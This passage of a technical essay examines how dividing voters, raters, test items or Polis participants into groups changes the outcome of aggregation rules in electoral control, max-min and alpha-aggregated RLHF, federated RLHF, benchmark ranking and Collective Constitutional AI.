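To make a candidate win, the chair sometimes has to put one of that candidate's supporters in a group the candidate loses. Suppose six voters put Q first, five put P first and three put R first, and R's supporters prefer Q to P. The chair wants P to win with two groups of seven under ties-eliminate. The chair puts four of P's supporters with three of Q's, so P wins that group 4–3. The other group has three supporters of Q, three of R and one of P, so Q and R tie and are both eliminated, leaving P the winner. If the chair put all five of P's supporters together,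 the other group would have at least four of Q's. Q would win that group and then beat P 9–5 in the final.

For plurality with ties-eliminate, Erdélyi and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of groups. For each group, the algorithm guesses either a winner and the winner's score, or two tied candidates and their score. It then checks whether the voters can produce that combination. The number of combinations is large but polynomial. The paper leaves open the case where the number of groups is part of the input.

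The problem becomes hard when voters belong to blocks, such as the residents of one building, and the chair must assign each whole block to the same group. Erdélyi and colleagues prove that making a candidate win is then NP-complete even under plurality with ties-eliminate. Maushagen and Rothe (2017) prove hardness for a broad class of rules that award points by rank, both for making a candidate win and for stopping one. An AI pipeline would have this restriction if, for example, it had to keep all the raters from one contractor together.

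Geographical restrictions cause similar difficulties under the group-vote rule. In *Gerrymandering on graphs*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2021) represent voters as points in a network and require each district to be connected. They prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the voters form a line and each district is an unbroken stretch of it, if the number of candidates can grow. With a fixed number of candidates, the problem is easy on a line. When the number can grow, their algorithm's running time is exponential only in the number of districts *k*, growing as 2.619ᵏ, so a long line with few districts is still manageable.

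Unequal voting weights can make the problem hard even without geographical limits. Gupta and colleagues cite a result by Ito and colleagues that the problem is NP-complete with two candidates and two districts, even if every voter is connected to every other. To win both districts, the chair may need to divide its candidate's supporters into two groups of nearly equal weight, and deciding whether a set of unequal numbers can be divided evenly is a standard NP-complete problem. If all votes have the same weight, the chair only needs to count them.

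A fixed rule for assigning voters may not remove the chair's power. In *Manipulating Districts to Win Elections*, everyone votes at the nearest ballot box, but the chair chooses where to put the boxes. Finding a winning set of sites is NP-complete even with two parties, but when there are few boxes, the chair can try every set. For example, there are only 161,700 ways to choose three sites from 100.

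Some restrictions on the allowed partitions make it easier to find the best one. *Ranking with Partitioning* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for drawing districts when they must be hierarchical rectangles, which are the pieces left after repeatedly cutting a rectangular map in two. This restriction also rules out many plans that a chair might prefer.

### When two kinds of control are the same

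Researchers commonly distinguish 44 types of control, of which 24 involve partitioning voters or candidates. Some pairs of types coincide, meaning that in every election the chair can succeed at both or at neither. Earlier researchers had found seven pairs that coincide under every voting rule. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) examines seven voting systems and reports 64 new cases of pairs that coincide and 1,901 of pairs that differ. If two types coincide, an algorithm or a hardness proof for one also applies to the other.

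Chavrimootoo and colleagues also prove that a constructive type never coincides with a destructive type, whatever the voting rule. Their proof uses an election with one candidate and one voter, in which the chair cannot change the outcome. If the candidate wins, the chair can achieve the constructive goal but not the destructive one. If the rule declares no winner, the reverse is true. So a designer who has shown that a pipeline resists attempts to elect a chosen response still has to consider attempts to block one.

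If a rule never produces ties, ties-eliminate and ties-promote always send the same candidates to the final. This holds for a plurality pipeline that breaks every tie by a fixed order. Each group then has exactly one nominee, so the chair can again search through pairs of candidates, and plurality loses the hardness it has under ties-promote.

### What hardness is worth as protection

NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases become as inputs grow, so finding a winning partition of a small panel can still be easy. Nine raters can be split into three groups of three in 280 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly. This count is 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!), divided by 3! because the order of the groups doesn't matter. The number of partitions grows quickly with the size of the panel.

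| Raters | Groups | Possible partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 groups of 3 | 280 |
| 15 | 3 groups of 5 | 126,126 |
| 25 | 5 groups of 5 | about 5.2 trillion |
| 81 | 9 groups of 9 | about 1.5 × 10⁶⁵ |

These totals overstate the work, because raters who cast the same vote are interchangeable. When four of the nine raters prefer B, the result depends only on how many of them are in each group. There are three possible patterns: 2, 2 and 0 (60 partitions); 3, 1 and 0 (40); and 2, 1 and 1 (180). B wins only with 2, 2 and 0. If nine of 25 raters prefer B, the 5.2 trillion ways to form five groups of five reduce to 16 patterns.

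A similar shortcut works whenever there are few candidates. For two groups under plurality, the chair only has to choose how many of each candidate's supporters go in the first group. With 1,000 voters and four candidates who have 250 supporters each, there are 251⁴ possibilities, or just under four billion, which an ordinary computer can check. The hardness proof for ties-promote relies on the number of candidates growing with the number of voters, so it offers little protection to a pipeline in which raters choose among two or four responses. The search is also easy when voters must stay together in a few blocks, since ten blocks can form two non-empty groups in only 511 ways.

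Hardness might matter in larger elections with many candidates, and Rothe and Schend tested how often it does. They generated 500 random elections for each of 36 combinations of sizes, ranging from 4 to 128 voters and 4 to 128 candidates. Their program tried one division of the voters after another. When the aim was to make the chair's candidate win, it started with the voters who most favored that candidate. If the program had not found an answer after ten minutes, it stopped and they counted the attempt as a failure, so the success rates are minimums.

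Finding a winning partition is hard in theory for plurality with ties-promote. The results depended on how the votes were distributed and what the chair wanted. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most favorable combination of sizes for the chair.

| Votes | Chair's aim | Elections in which the program succeeded | Searches that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and random | Make a candidate win | 0–54% | 24% |
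| Independent and random | Stop a candidate | 55–100% | 4% |
| Two dominant opinions | Make a candidate win | 0–13% | 23% |
| Two dominant opinions | Stop a candidate | 15–59% | 35% |

Rothe and Schend conclude that a chair can often solve these problems in practice. Most searches finished within the limit, and many of the failures were elections in which no partition would have worked. One explanation they offer is that hardness proofs rely on elaborately constructed elections, which random voting seldom produces. But real raters don't vote at random, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a chair could succeed in a particular pipeline. The program was also simple and ran on a desktop computer from around 2012. A better search or a faster machine would leave fewer cases unsolved.

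Theory limits how reliable any fast method can be. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, explain that a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem must make more than polynomially many errors among the inputs of each length, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. But there are 2ⁿ *n*-bit inputs, so a method can make that many errors and still be right almost every time. They describe artificially padded NP-complete problems for which a simple method errs on at most about 2^√*n* inputs. For 100-bit inputs, this is at most about 1,000 errors among 10³⁰ inputs.

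A chair needs only one partition that works for the votes at hand, not a method that works for every election, and can check any partition by counting the votes. An auditor who wants to show that no partition could have changed the result has a harder task, because a failed search proves this only if it was exhaustive. Erdélyi and colleagues favor publishing efficient algorithms for control, as cryptographers publish attacks on ciphers, so that people who choose voting systems can see which weaknesses they are accepting.

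## Rater pools divided by demographic group, client or task

When the second stage of a pipeline takes a minimum across groups, a chair may not need to search for a partition. Suppose 100 raters value two responses, X and Y, from 0 to 1. Sixty value X at 0.9, thirty at 0.8 and ten at 0.1, while all 100 value Y at 0.6. X has the higher overall average, 0.79. A designer worried about the ten could give each kind of rater its own group and choose the response whose lowest group average is highest, a rule known as *max-min*. Y then wins, because its lowest group average is 0.6 and X's is 0.1.

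If the designer puts the ten in with the thirty, the average for X in this group of forty is (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/40 = 0.625. That is now X's lowest group average, but it is still just above 0.6, so X wins. Merging the groups offsets the ten dissenters' low ratings with the thirty's high ones, and splitting them again restores the dissenters' veto. The ten would also have a veto if they shared a group with as many as 24 of the thirty, because the group's average would still be below 0.6.

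The average of a merged group always lies between the averages of its parts, so merging groups can raise a response's lowest group average but never lower it. Splitting groups has the opposite effect. Regrouping doesn't change Y's score, because everyone agrees about Y. A chair who favors the divisive response therefore only has to merge groups, while one who favors Y only has to split them. With a single group, max-min compares the responses' overall averages. With 100 groups of one, it compares the score each response gets from its least satisfied individual.

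### A separate reward model for each group

In RLHF, the groups' values come from reward models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) explain in *MaxMin-RLHF* how a single reward model can fail a minority. If group *u* provides a share *η*ᵤ of the feedback and prefers one response to another with probability *p*ᵤ, a single model fitted to everyone's choices learns the average Σ *η*ᵤ*p*ᵤ. They prove that the resulting language model falls short of the best one for group *u* by at least an amount proportional to *ε*(1 − *η*ᵤ), where *ε* measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. This minimum shortfall is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual preferences.

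Their alternative fits a reward model *r*ᵤ for each group and trains the language model *π* towards this objective:

max over *π* of [ min over *u* of E[*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) ]

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is the language model's response. The last term, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point *π*₀, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model to serve that group better.

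The raters have no group labels at the start. The developer chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices. It then refits each reward model to its assigned raters and repeats the two steps until the groups stop changing. In the larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 raters of two kinds, using prompts that described each kind's preferences. The algorithm had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. But the researchers had created the two kinds and set the number of groups to two, and real raters may not fall into a known number of groups.

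With equal numbers of each kind, a single reward model predicted the choices of the two kinds with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one kind outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the trained language models with the original model on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. On three pairs of opposed preferences, single-reward models trained on ten-to-one data won 45% to 46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while the max-min models won 56% to 60%. The test was small, but the max-min models did better on all three pairs. Part of the gap comes from the unequal numbers, since single-reward models trained on an even mix won 52% to 54% by the same standards.

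Chakraborty and colleagues take the max-min idea from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory that society should maximize the utility of its worst-off individual. When applied to groups, the rule protects the worst-off group instead. In the merging example, the ten raters are equally badly off under both partitions, but the rule protects them only when they have a group of their own.

A small minority may still gain little from having its own group, because its reward model has few comparisons to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the earlier experiments, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers short ones. Under max-min, the minority's results got worse as its share of the data shrank, and it needed roughly a 20% share to come close to parity with the majority. The error bound for a group's reward model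 shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplies, so a group with a quarter as much data has a bound about twice as large. A chair who puts ten raters in their own group therefore gives them a veto, but it depends on a reward model that may misrepresent their preferences.

Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this problem by learning a set of common traits from everyone's comparisons and estimating only how much weight each group gives each trait. This improved win rates by up to 20% over the original method. The method makes small groups more practical, which gives a designer more freedom to create them. Their analysis assumes that somebody has already assigned raters to groups.

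### Rules between the average and the minimum

The minimum ignores every group but one, and an average can leave one group far behind. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of rules that covers both and everything in between. For rewards *r*₁ to *r*_N, *alpha aggregation* gives

(1/*α*) log[ (1/*N*) Σ exp(*α**r*ᵢ) ]

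when *α* is not zero, and the ordinary average when it is. As *α* falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest reward, and as *α* rises towards infinity it approaches the highest. Park and colleagues chose this family because it satisfies six standard conditions from social choice theory. One of them, symmetry, says that it should not matter which person holds which reward.

Park and colleagues apply the formula to individual raters. For the 100 raters in the merging example, X then beats Y unless *α* is below about −3.8. If the formula is applied instead to the averages of the three groups, weighted equally, X ties with Y when *α* is zero and loses for every negative *α*, because X's group averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.6. If the ten raters join the thirty, both of X's group averages are above 0.6 and X wins for every *α*. The choice of groups can therefore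 matter more than *α*, which is meant to control how much the rule protects the worst-off.

This happens because the groups have equal weight whatever their size, and because the formula is applied only at the second stage. Alpha aggregation is a quasi-arithmetic mean, so if a designer also used it within the groups and weighted each group by its size, the partition would make no difference.

A chair can also exploit equal group weights by splitting a group of people who agree. Splitting the sixty raters who like X most into two groups of thirty raises the plain average of the group values for X from 0.6 to 0.675, and X wins. Splitting the ten dissenters into two groups of five instead lowers it to 0.475, and Y wins. Neither split affects max-min, because replacing a group with two that have the same average leaves the minimum unchanged. However, a chair can manipulate max-min by merging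 groups that disagree.

### Tests with countries and US demographic groups

In their December 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues compared the average, minimum and maximum with an adaptive version of alpha aggregation. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. In one task the model estimated the share of people who would choose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. The researchers treated each country as one group and weighted the countries equally. A separate predictor estimated each country's opinions, and the reward measured how closely the model's answer matched that estimate.

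The adaptive rule combines the rewards of *G* groups as log[(1/*G*) Σ exp(*α*ᵢ*r*ᵢ)], where each group has its own weight:

*α*ᵢ = exp((1 − *h*ᵢ)/0.1) / Σ exp((1 − *h*ⱼ)/0.1)

Here *h*ᵢ is the group's past score. A group that trails another by 0.02 gets about 1.2 times the other's weight, and a group that trails by 0.5 gets about 148 times. The rule therefore behaves much like an average when groups have similar scores and like a minimum when one is far behind. As with the minimum, merging groups can change the rule's choice. If the groups' past scores equal their values for X in the merging example, the adaptive rule chooses Y with three groups and X with two.

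Srewa and colleagues measured fairness with an index that equals 1 when every group has the same score. For each question, they divide the standard deviation of the groups' scores by their mean, square the result, add 1 and take the reciprocal. The index is the average over all questions. These are the results for the ranking task when the reward gave more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly:

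| Rule for combining countries | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best fairness index and the best average score, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The minimum rule, which is meant to protect that country, did worst for it. One possible reason is that the rule takes the lowest score on each question separately, so a different country can set the reward each time. The differences are also small, and even the maximum rule, which uses the score of the most satisfied country, came close to the others. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that opinions in these surveys may be relatively easy to reconcile.

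The fairness index can be high even when a model serves all countries equally badly. In one version of the task with estimated percentages, the index was 1.00 for exact agreement with each country's ranking, but the model achieved that agreement at most 29% of the time.

In *APPA*, from April 2026, Srewa and colleagues tested a revised version of the adaptive rule on three models with between 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters. The revised rule smooths each group's past scores and returns to a plain average only when the fairness index reaches 0.99, instead of 0.9. They again used countries as groups, and added a US survey whose groups include Republicans, Protestants, men, Southerners and people earning over $100,000. The table shows the score of the worst-served group in the ranking task.

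| Groups | Model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US demographic groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US demographic groups | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US demographic groups | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

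APPA's gain of up to 28% over averaging comes from the first row. Part of that gain arises because averaging pushed the score for Gemma's worst-served country below the 0.434 it had before this training. APPA improved on that starting score by about 6%. When the same model estimated percentages for each country, the worst-served country scored 0.843 under APPA and 0.812 under averaging, a gain of 4%. In the ranking task for the US groups, the worst-served group scored slightly higher under the minimum rule than under APPA on two of the three models.

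In both studies, the groups came from the surveys, and the researchers chose to give each group an equal voice as a client. A country of a few million people therefore counts as much as one with more than a billion. The US groups are not a strict partition, because one person can be a Republican, a Protestant and a man, and so contribute to several groups. Both studies show how much the second-stage rule for combining groups matters when the list of groups is fixed, but not how the results would change if neighboring countries shared a client or a large country had several.

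### Clients sorted by their own preferences

An algorithm can also form the groups during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, replace the reward model with a *selector*, a model that reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The basic method, FedBis, uses federated learning to train one selector for all clients. Its extension, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors on different groups of clients.

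FedBiscuit first trains each selector on randomly sampled clients so that the selectors begin to differ. The server then sends all the selectors to every client at regular intervals. Each client tests them on held-out comparisons and reports each selector's error, and the server assigns the client to the selector with the smallest error.

Without balancing, this procedure might assign most clients to one selector and almost none to another. Wu and colleagues worry that a selector with few clients would overfit to their preferences, so the server caps the largest group and moves the surplus clients to selectors that fit them less well. It repeats this until group sizes differ by at most one. After training, the selectors vote on pairs of new responses, and the majority's choices are used to train the language model. The number of selectors is odd to avoid ties.

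This is a group-vote rule, and balancing can unintentionally pack and crack a majority, producing the same partition that a hostile chair would choose. Suppose there are 15 clients and three selectors. Nine clients share one set of preferences, three have a second and three have a third. Sorting by fit gives groups of nine, three and three. Balancing caps the large group at five and moves its four surplus clients, two to each small group. Suppose also that both small camps disagree with the nine about a pair of responses. If each selector follows the majority of its clients, the nine win their own group 5–0 and lose the other two 3–2. Six of the 15 clients therefore decide the result, which is the smallest minority that can win with three groups of five.

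Real selectors are trained models and may not follow the majority of their clients so exactly. Balancing the groups also benefits the majority, because very unequal groups would let an even smaller minority win.

Wu and colleagues ran the same data with one, three and five groups, so their study is a partial test of how much grouping matters. For summarization, the clients were 53 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained Gemma-2B model's summaries to human-written ones.

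| Model used as selector | One group | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

Changing the number of groups changed the result by up to 13 percentage points, but the direction of the change depended on the model used as the selector. The number of groups also affected how much training each selector received. All versions had 500 rounds of training with five clients in each, so each of five selectors received about a fifth of the updates that a single selector did. Wu and colleagues add that the people who compared the summaries had met periodically to agree on standards, which left little disagreement for the groups to capture.

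They expected grouping to help more with question answering, where they divided Reddit comparisons among 200 artificial clients with different mixes of topics. The results were too close to show whether it did. With one set of prompts, LLaMA-2's answers beat GPT-4's 5.25% of the time with one group, 5.63% with three and 5.42% with five, each with a margin of about 0.3 points.

Park and colleagues give a theoretical reason why an intermediate number of groups is likely to work best. They study a design that sorts raters into clusters and trains a separate language model for each. As the number of clusters increases, one part of their bound on the total error grows because more models have to learn from the same data, while another part shrinks because the raters in each cluster are more alike. A designer can use this trade-off to justify a number of groups on statistical grounds, but when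 the groups' results go into a single vote, that number also affects which minorities can win.

### Dividing by task

Developers also group test items, usually by task, when they rank AI systems. If system A beats system B on five of nine items, the items can be split into three tasks so that B wins two of them, as with the nine raters. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, compared two procedures for ranking language systems, both of which start by ranking all the systems on each item. A *one-level* ranking adds up each system's ranks over all the items across all tasks. A *two-level* ranking adds up each system's ranks within each task, uses these totals to rank the systems on that task, and then adds up each system's task ranks.

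The one-level and two-level procedures can disagree for two reasons. A task with 1,000 items dominates the one-level result but contributes only one ranking to the two-level result. Reducing a task to a ranking also discards margins, just as reducing a group to a single vote does.

Colombo and colleagues measured the correlation between the one-level and two-level rankings on nine collections of evaluation scores, covering summaries, dialogue, image descriptions and translation. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. They also ranked the systems by a plain average of the scores, and in eight of the nine collections each of the three methods put a different system first. Correlations near zero are surprisingly low for two summaries of the same item rankings, so other benchmarks may show closer agreement.

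Most of the "tasks" in these collections were different metrics applied to the same texts. For summaries, the metrics included five variants of ROUGE, a score based on the words that a summary shares with a reference text. Treating each variant as a task gives ROUGE five votes, while BLEU, another word-overlap score, has one. A benchmark designer could reduce ROUGE's influence by merging its variants into one task, or increase it by adding more variants.

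Two-level ranking has an advantage when some tasks are unreliable. Colombo and colleagues simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order of the systems in some tasks. They counted how many tasks they had to corrupt before more than three quarters of system pairs were ranked in the wrong order. At three levels of agreement between the uncorrupted scores, this took 2, 3 and 5 tasks for the plain average; 5, 7 and 10 for the one-level ranking; and 10, 11 and 11 for the two-level ranking. A corrupted task can contribute only one bad ranking in the two-level procedure, however extreme its scores are.

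### Choosing a panel instead of a partition

A designer who wants to protect a minority could keep the raters in one pool and decide how many seats each group has on a panel. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for detecting toxic comments. Its model is trained to predict how each of 17,280 people would rate a comment, based on that person's past ratings and background. The designer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women with certain political or racial identities. The system repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen people who fit the description and predicts their ratings. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median across juries.

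Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the dataset, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's classifications.

Choosing a jury differs from choosing a partition because all the jurors' ratings go into one average, so every group's margin counts toward the result. The number of seats works like a voting weight. In the merging example, a jury with four seats for each of the three kinds of rater would value X at 0.6, the same as Y. If the dissenters had five of the twelve seats instead, X would lose, and anyone who read the specification could see that a tenth of the raters held those five seats. Under max-min, the dissenters have a veto once they are a separate group, and the design has no number for how much weight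 that gives them.

Juries still depend on the available categories. If the dataset gave the thirty and the ten the same label, the designer could only assign eight seats to the combined group of forty. Random selection would give the dissenters two of those seats on average, and the typical jury would value X at about 0.72. Gordon and colleagues note that the dataset determines which characteristics a designer can use, and that these must be broad enough to cover the people with a stake in the decision. Their system also lets designers pick individual jurors when no category fits. It can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who sits on the jury.

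### Whether demographic groups should be the units

One argument for dividing raters by demographic group is that some groups have more at stake in a decision or know more about it. For example, Gordon and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ people may be better able than the general public to judge comments that target transgender people. They also suggest that women and Black people should be central to juries about harassment because they are common targets of it. In a pooled majority vote, every rater's vote counts equally, regardless of their stake or knowledge.

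Another argument for counting groups separately is that a group with distinctive preferences can lose nearly every vote in a pooled count, whereas someone who loses one vote may usually win the next. Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem applies to such groups, since a single reward model serves them worse the smaller and more distinctive they are. Counting them separately gives them influence they could not gain by persuading a few more raters.

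The main objection is that someone must choose the groups, and different choices protect different people. Dividing raters by country protects small countries but not minorities within them. Dividing them separately by sex, income and religion may not protect people with a particular combination of the three, if their views disappear into each average. Gordon and colleagues avoid treating groups as uniform by modeling each person individually and allowing seats for combined identities, but most combinations have few raters. Splitting groups finely enough to represent these combinations leads to the data shortage that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

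A designer who pools all raters without listing groups is still choosing whose views count most, because pooling gives the largest camp the most influence. Gordon and colleagues argue that standard training makes this choice without stating it. Their argument supports choosing groups openly, but it doesn't show which groups to choose. The case for a group is strongest when it rests on something other than how its members voted, such as being the target of the comments under review, and when the designer fixes the list before seeing the votes. A designer who defines the groups afterwards could find a demographic label for almost any set of dissenters, or a broader label that hides them.

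The designer can also check how far the result depends on the list. If each kind of rater stays together, there are five ways to group the three kinds in the merging example. Max-min chooses Y under the two groupings that keep the ten dissenters separate and X under the other three. The designer therefore has to decide whether ten raters who strongly dislike X should be able to block it when the other ninety prefer it.

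## Opinion groups found by clustering

Software can find groups in the votes, so a designer doesn't have to pick them from a list. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, used this approach when they asked about 1,000 US adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Their method, Collective Constitutional AI, turns the answers into a *constitution*, a written list of principles for training a model. The groups help determine which answers are included.

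### From votes to a trained model

Participants used Polis, an open-source web platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues started the conversation with 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

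Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software divides the participants:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant hasn't seen a statement, it fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
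2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map by principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into clusters by *k*-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centers, moves each center to the middle of its points, and repeats. The first pass makes 100 small clusters, and later passes combine these into two, three, four or five groups.
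4. It picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one. A new number has to win four times in a row before the software adopts it.

Each statement then gets a group-aware consensus score. For a statement *s*, this is

GAC(*s*) = Π P(agree | *g*, *s*), multiplied over all groups *g*.

Polis estimates each probability as (agree votes in the group + 1)/(all votes in the group + 2). The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and they barely change it once many people have.

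The software found two groups, with roughly 65% and 35% of the participants. A published figure gives their sizes as 708 and 386, a total of 1,094, although the study had 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues explain in Anthropic's account of the project that the figure shows the raw data, before they removed invalid participants, and that the final numbers differ slightly.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by score and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. This put the effective threshold at 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed.

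They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as a principle for choosing between responses, such as choosing the most respectful one. During training, a grader model applies a principle to pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the final model learns from these decisions.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained a second model in the same way on the staff-written constitution, which shared about half its concepts with the public one. The two models did equally well on tests of language and math, and the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a bias test. They didn't train a model using the same votes but different groups, so we don't know how much the partition affects the finished model. Replacing the whole constitution made only modest differences on these tests, so swapping a few statements near the threshold would probably make smaller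 ones.

### How the score depends on the groups

Multiplying lets even a small group block a statement that it strongly opposes. In the Anthropic project, this kept two opposing statements out of the constitution because neither had enough support in both groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

*Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organization behind Polis, warns that scores can vary significantly with the choice of groups. One reason is that each additional group multiplies the score by another factor below 1. With equal support in every group, passing a threshold of 0.723 takes about 85% agreement with two groups, 90% with three and 94% with five. If a designer fixed the threshold in advance, finding more groups would shorten the constitution. Huang and colleagues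 instead chose the threshold to get the number of ideas they wanted, so it would have fallen along with the scores. In their design, the partition matters because it can change the order of the statements.

The order can change because the product doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. If the groups contain 65% and 35% of participants, a statement that everyone in the larger group supports still fails when 28% of the smaller group, about 10% of all participants, don't agree with it. If everyone who doesn't agree is in the larger group, it takes about 18% of participants to block the statement. A statement with 89% support overall can therefore fail while another with 83% passes.

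Who is grouped with whom also matters, even when the groups are the same size. Take four equal blocs of participants and two statements, S and T. Support for S is 90% in blocs 1 and 2 and 70% in blocs 3 and 4. Support for T is 100% in blocs 1 and 3 and 60% in blocs 2 and 4. Both statements have 80% support overall.

| Groups | Score of S | Score of T | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs 1 and 2; blocs 3 and 4 | 0.63 | 0.64 | T |
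| Blocs 1 and 3; blocs 2 and 4 | 0.64 | 0.60 | S |
| Blocs 1 and 4; blocs 2 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Tie |
| Each bloc separate | 0.40 | 0.36 | S |

For two groups of equal size, the score is the square of overall support minus the square of half the gap between the groups' levels of support. S and T have the same overall support, so the one that divides the groups less ranks higher. Pairing bloc 1 with bloc 2 hides the disagreement about T inside each group, and pairing bloc 1 with bloc 3 hides the disagreement about S.

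A chair who could assign people to groups freely could raise a statement's score by dividing its supporters evenly between the groups, and lower it by separating its supporters from everyone else. If everyone who rejects a statement is in one large group with no supporters, the score is close to zero, even if 95% of participants agree with it.

Splitting a group into two halves that vote alike can also change the ranking of statements, because the product then counts that group's support twice. Suppose one statement has 95% support in the first group and 80% in the second, and another has 80% and 94%. The first statement leads by 0.76 to 0.75. If the software splits the second group into two similar halves, the other statement leads by 0.71 to 0.61. Such a split would have no effect under a max-min rule.

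### Who can move the clusters

Polis groups participants by their votes, so nobody chooses the partition directly. But the software's developer, the convener who runs the conversation and the participants all make choices that affect the clustering. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) traces these choices through 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters.

The developer sets the limit of two to five groups, so the software has to divide the participants even if they mostly agree. In the Anthropic project, the shares who agreed and disagreed with the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. Statements with equal support in both groups keep their order relative to each other, but a statement with uneven support can rank lower because of this forced division.

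Polis updates its groups while people are still voting, and its developer also chose to start each new calculation from the previous one. It carries over the map's axes, the cluster centers and the count used to decide when to adopt a new number of groups. The final groups can therefore depend on the order in which votes arrived and on when the convener removed statements.

To see how much this matters, Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, keeping the software's other settings. The result matched the number Polis reported in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Polis had reported five groups in three conversations, while the recomputation found five in twelve. The random starting point of the map calculation explains little of the difference, since repeated draws in a separate check gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases.

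Gelauff cautions that neither count is more correct. The study didn't measure whether the consensus rankings changed. Two runs can find the same number of groups but with different members, or different numbers of groups but the same leading statements. In the four-bloc example, T leads when the software pairs bloc 1 with bloc 2, and S leads when it finds all four blocs, but this shows only that a reversal is possible.

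Outsiders can't easily check which groups a different calculation would have produced during the conversation. Polis exports the final state but not the earlier ones, and Gelauff couldn't reproduce the reported clusters from the exported data.

The convener influences the groups by writing and rejecting statements. In Gelauff's data, the median convener wrote 23 statements before voting began, and these made up about 18% of the final set. Conveners can also reject statements that people have already voted on. The software then sets those votes to zero when it draws the map, so disagreement over the rejected statements no longer separates people.

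This gives a convener an indirect way to choose between the pairings in the four-bloc example. Suppose blocs 1 and 2 disagree with blocs 3 and 4 about privacy, while blocs 1 and 3 disagree with blocs 2 and 4 about humor. If the conversation has ten statements about privacy and five about humor, people who disagree about privacy will be further apart on the map, so dividing it into two groups will pair bloc 1 with bloc 2 and put T first. If those numbers are reversed, it will pair bloc 1 with bloc 3 and put S first. The convener could affect the pairing by accident, for example by being stricter about duplicate statements on one topic.

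In the Anthropic project, the Collective Intelligence Project did the moderation alone, using criteria set in advance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions were matters of judgment. They think the 21 starting statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were more likely to see them. This is a good argument about the list of statements, but it is weaker for the groups if each calculation starts from the previous result, since early votes then help set the starting point for later calculations.

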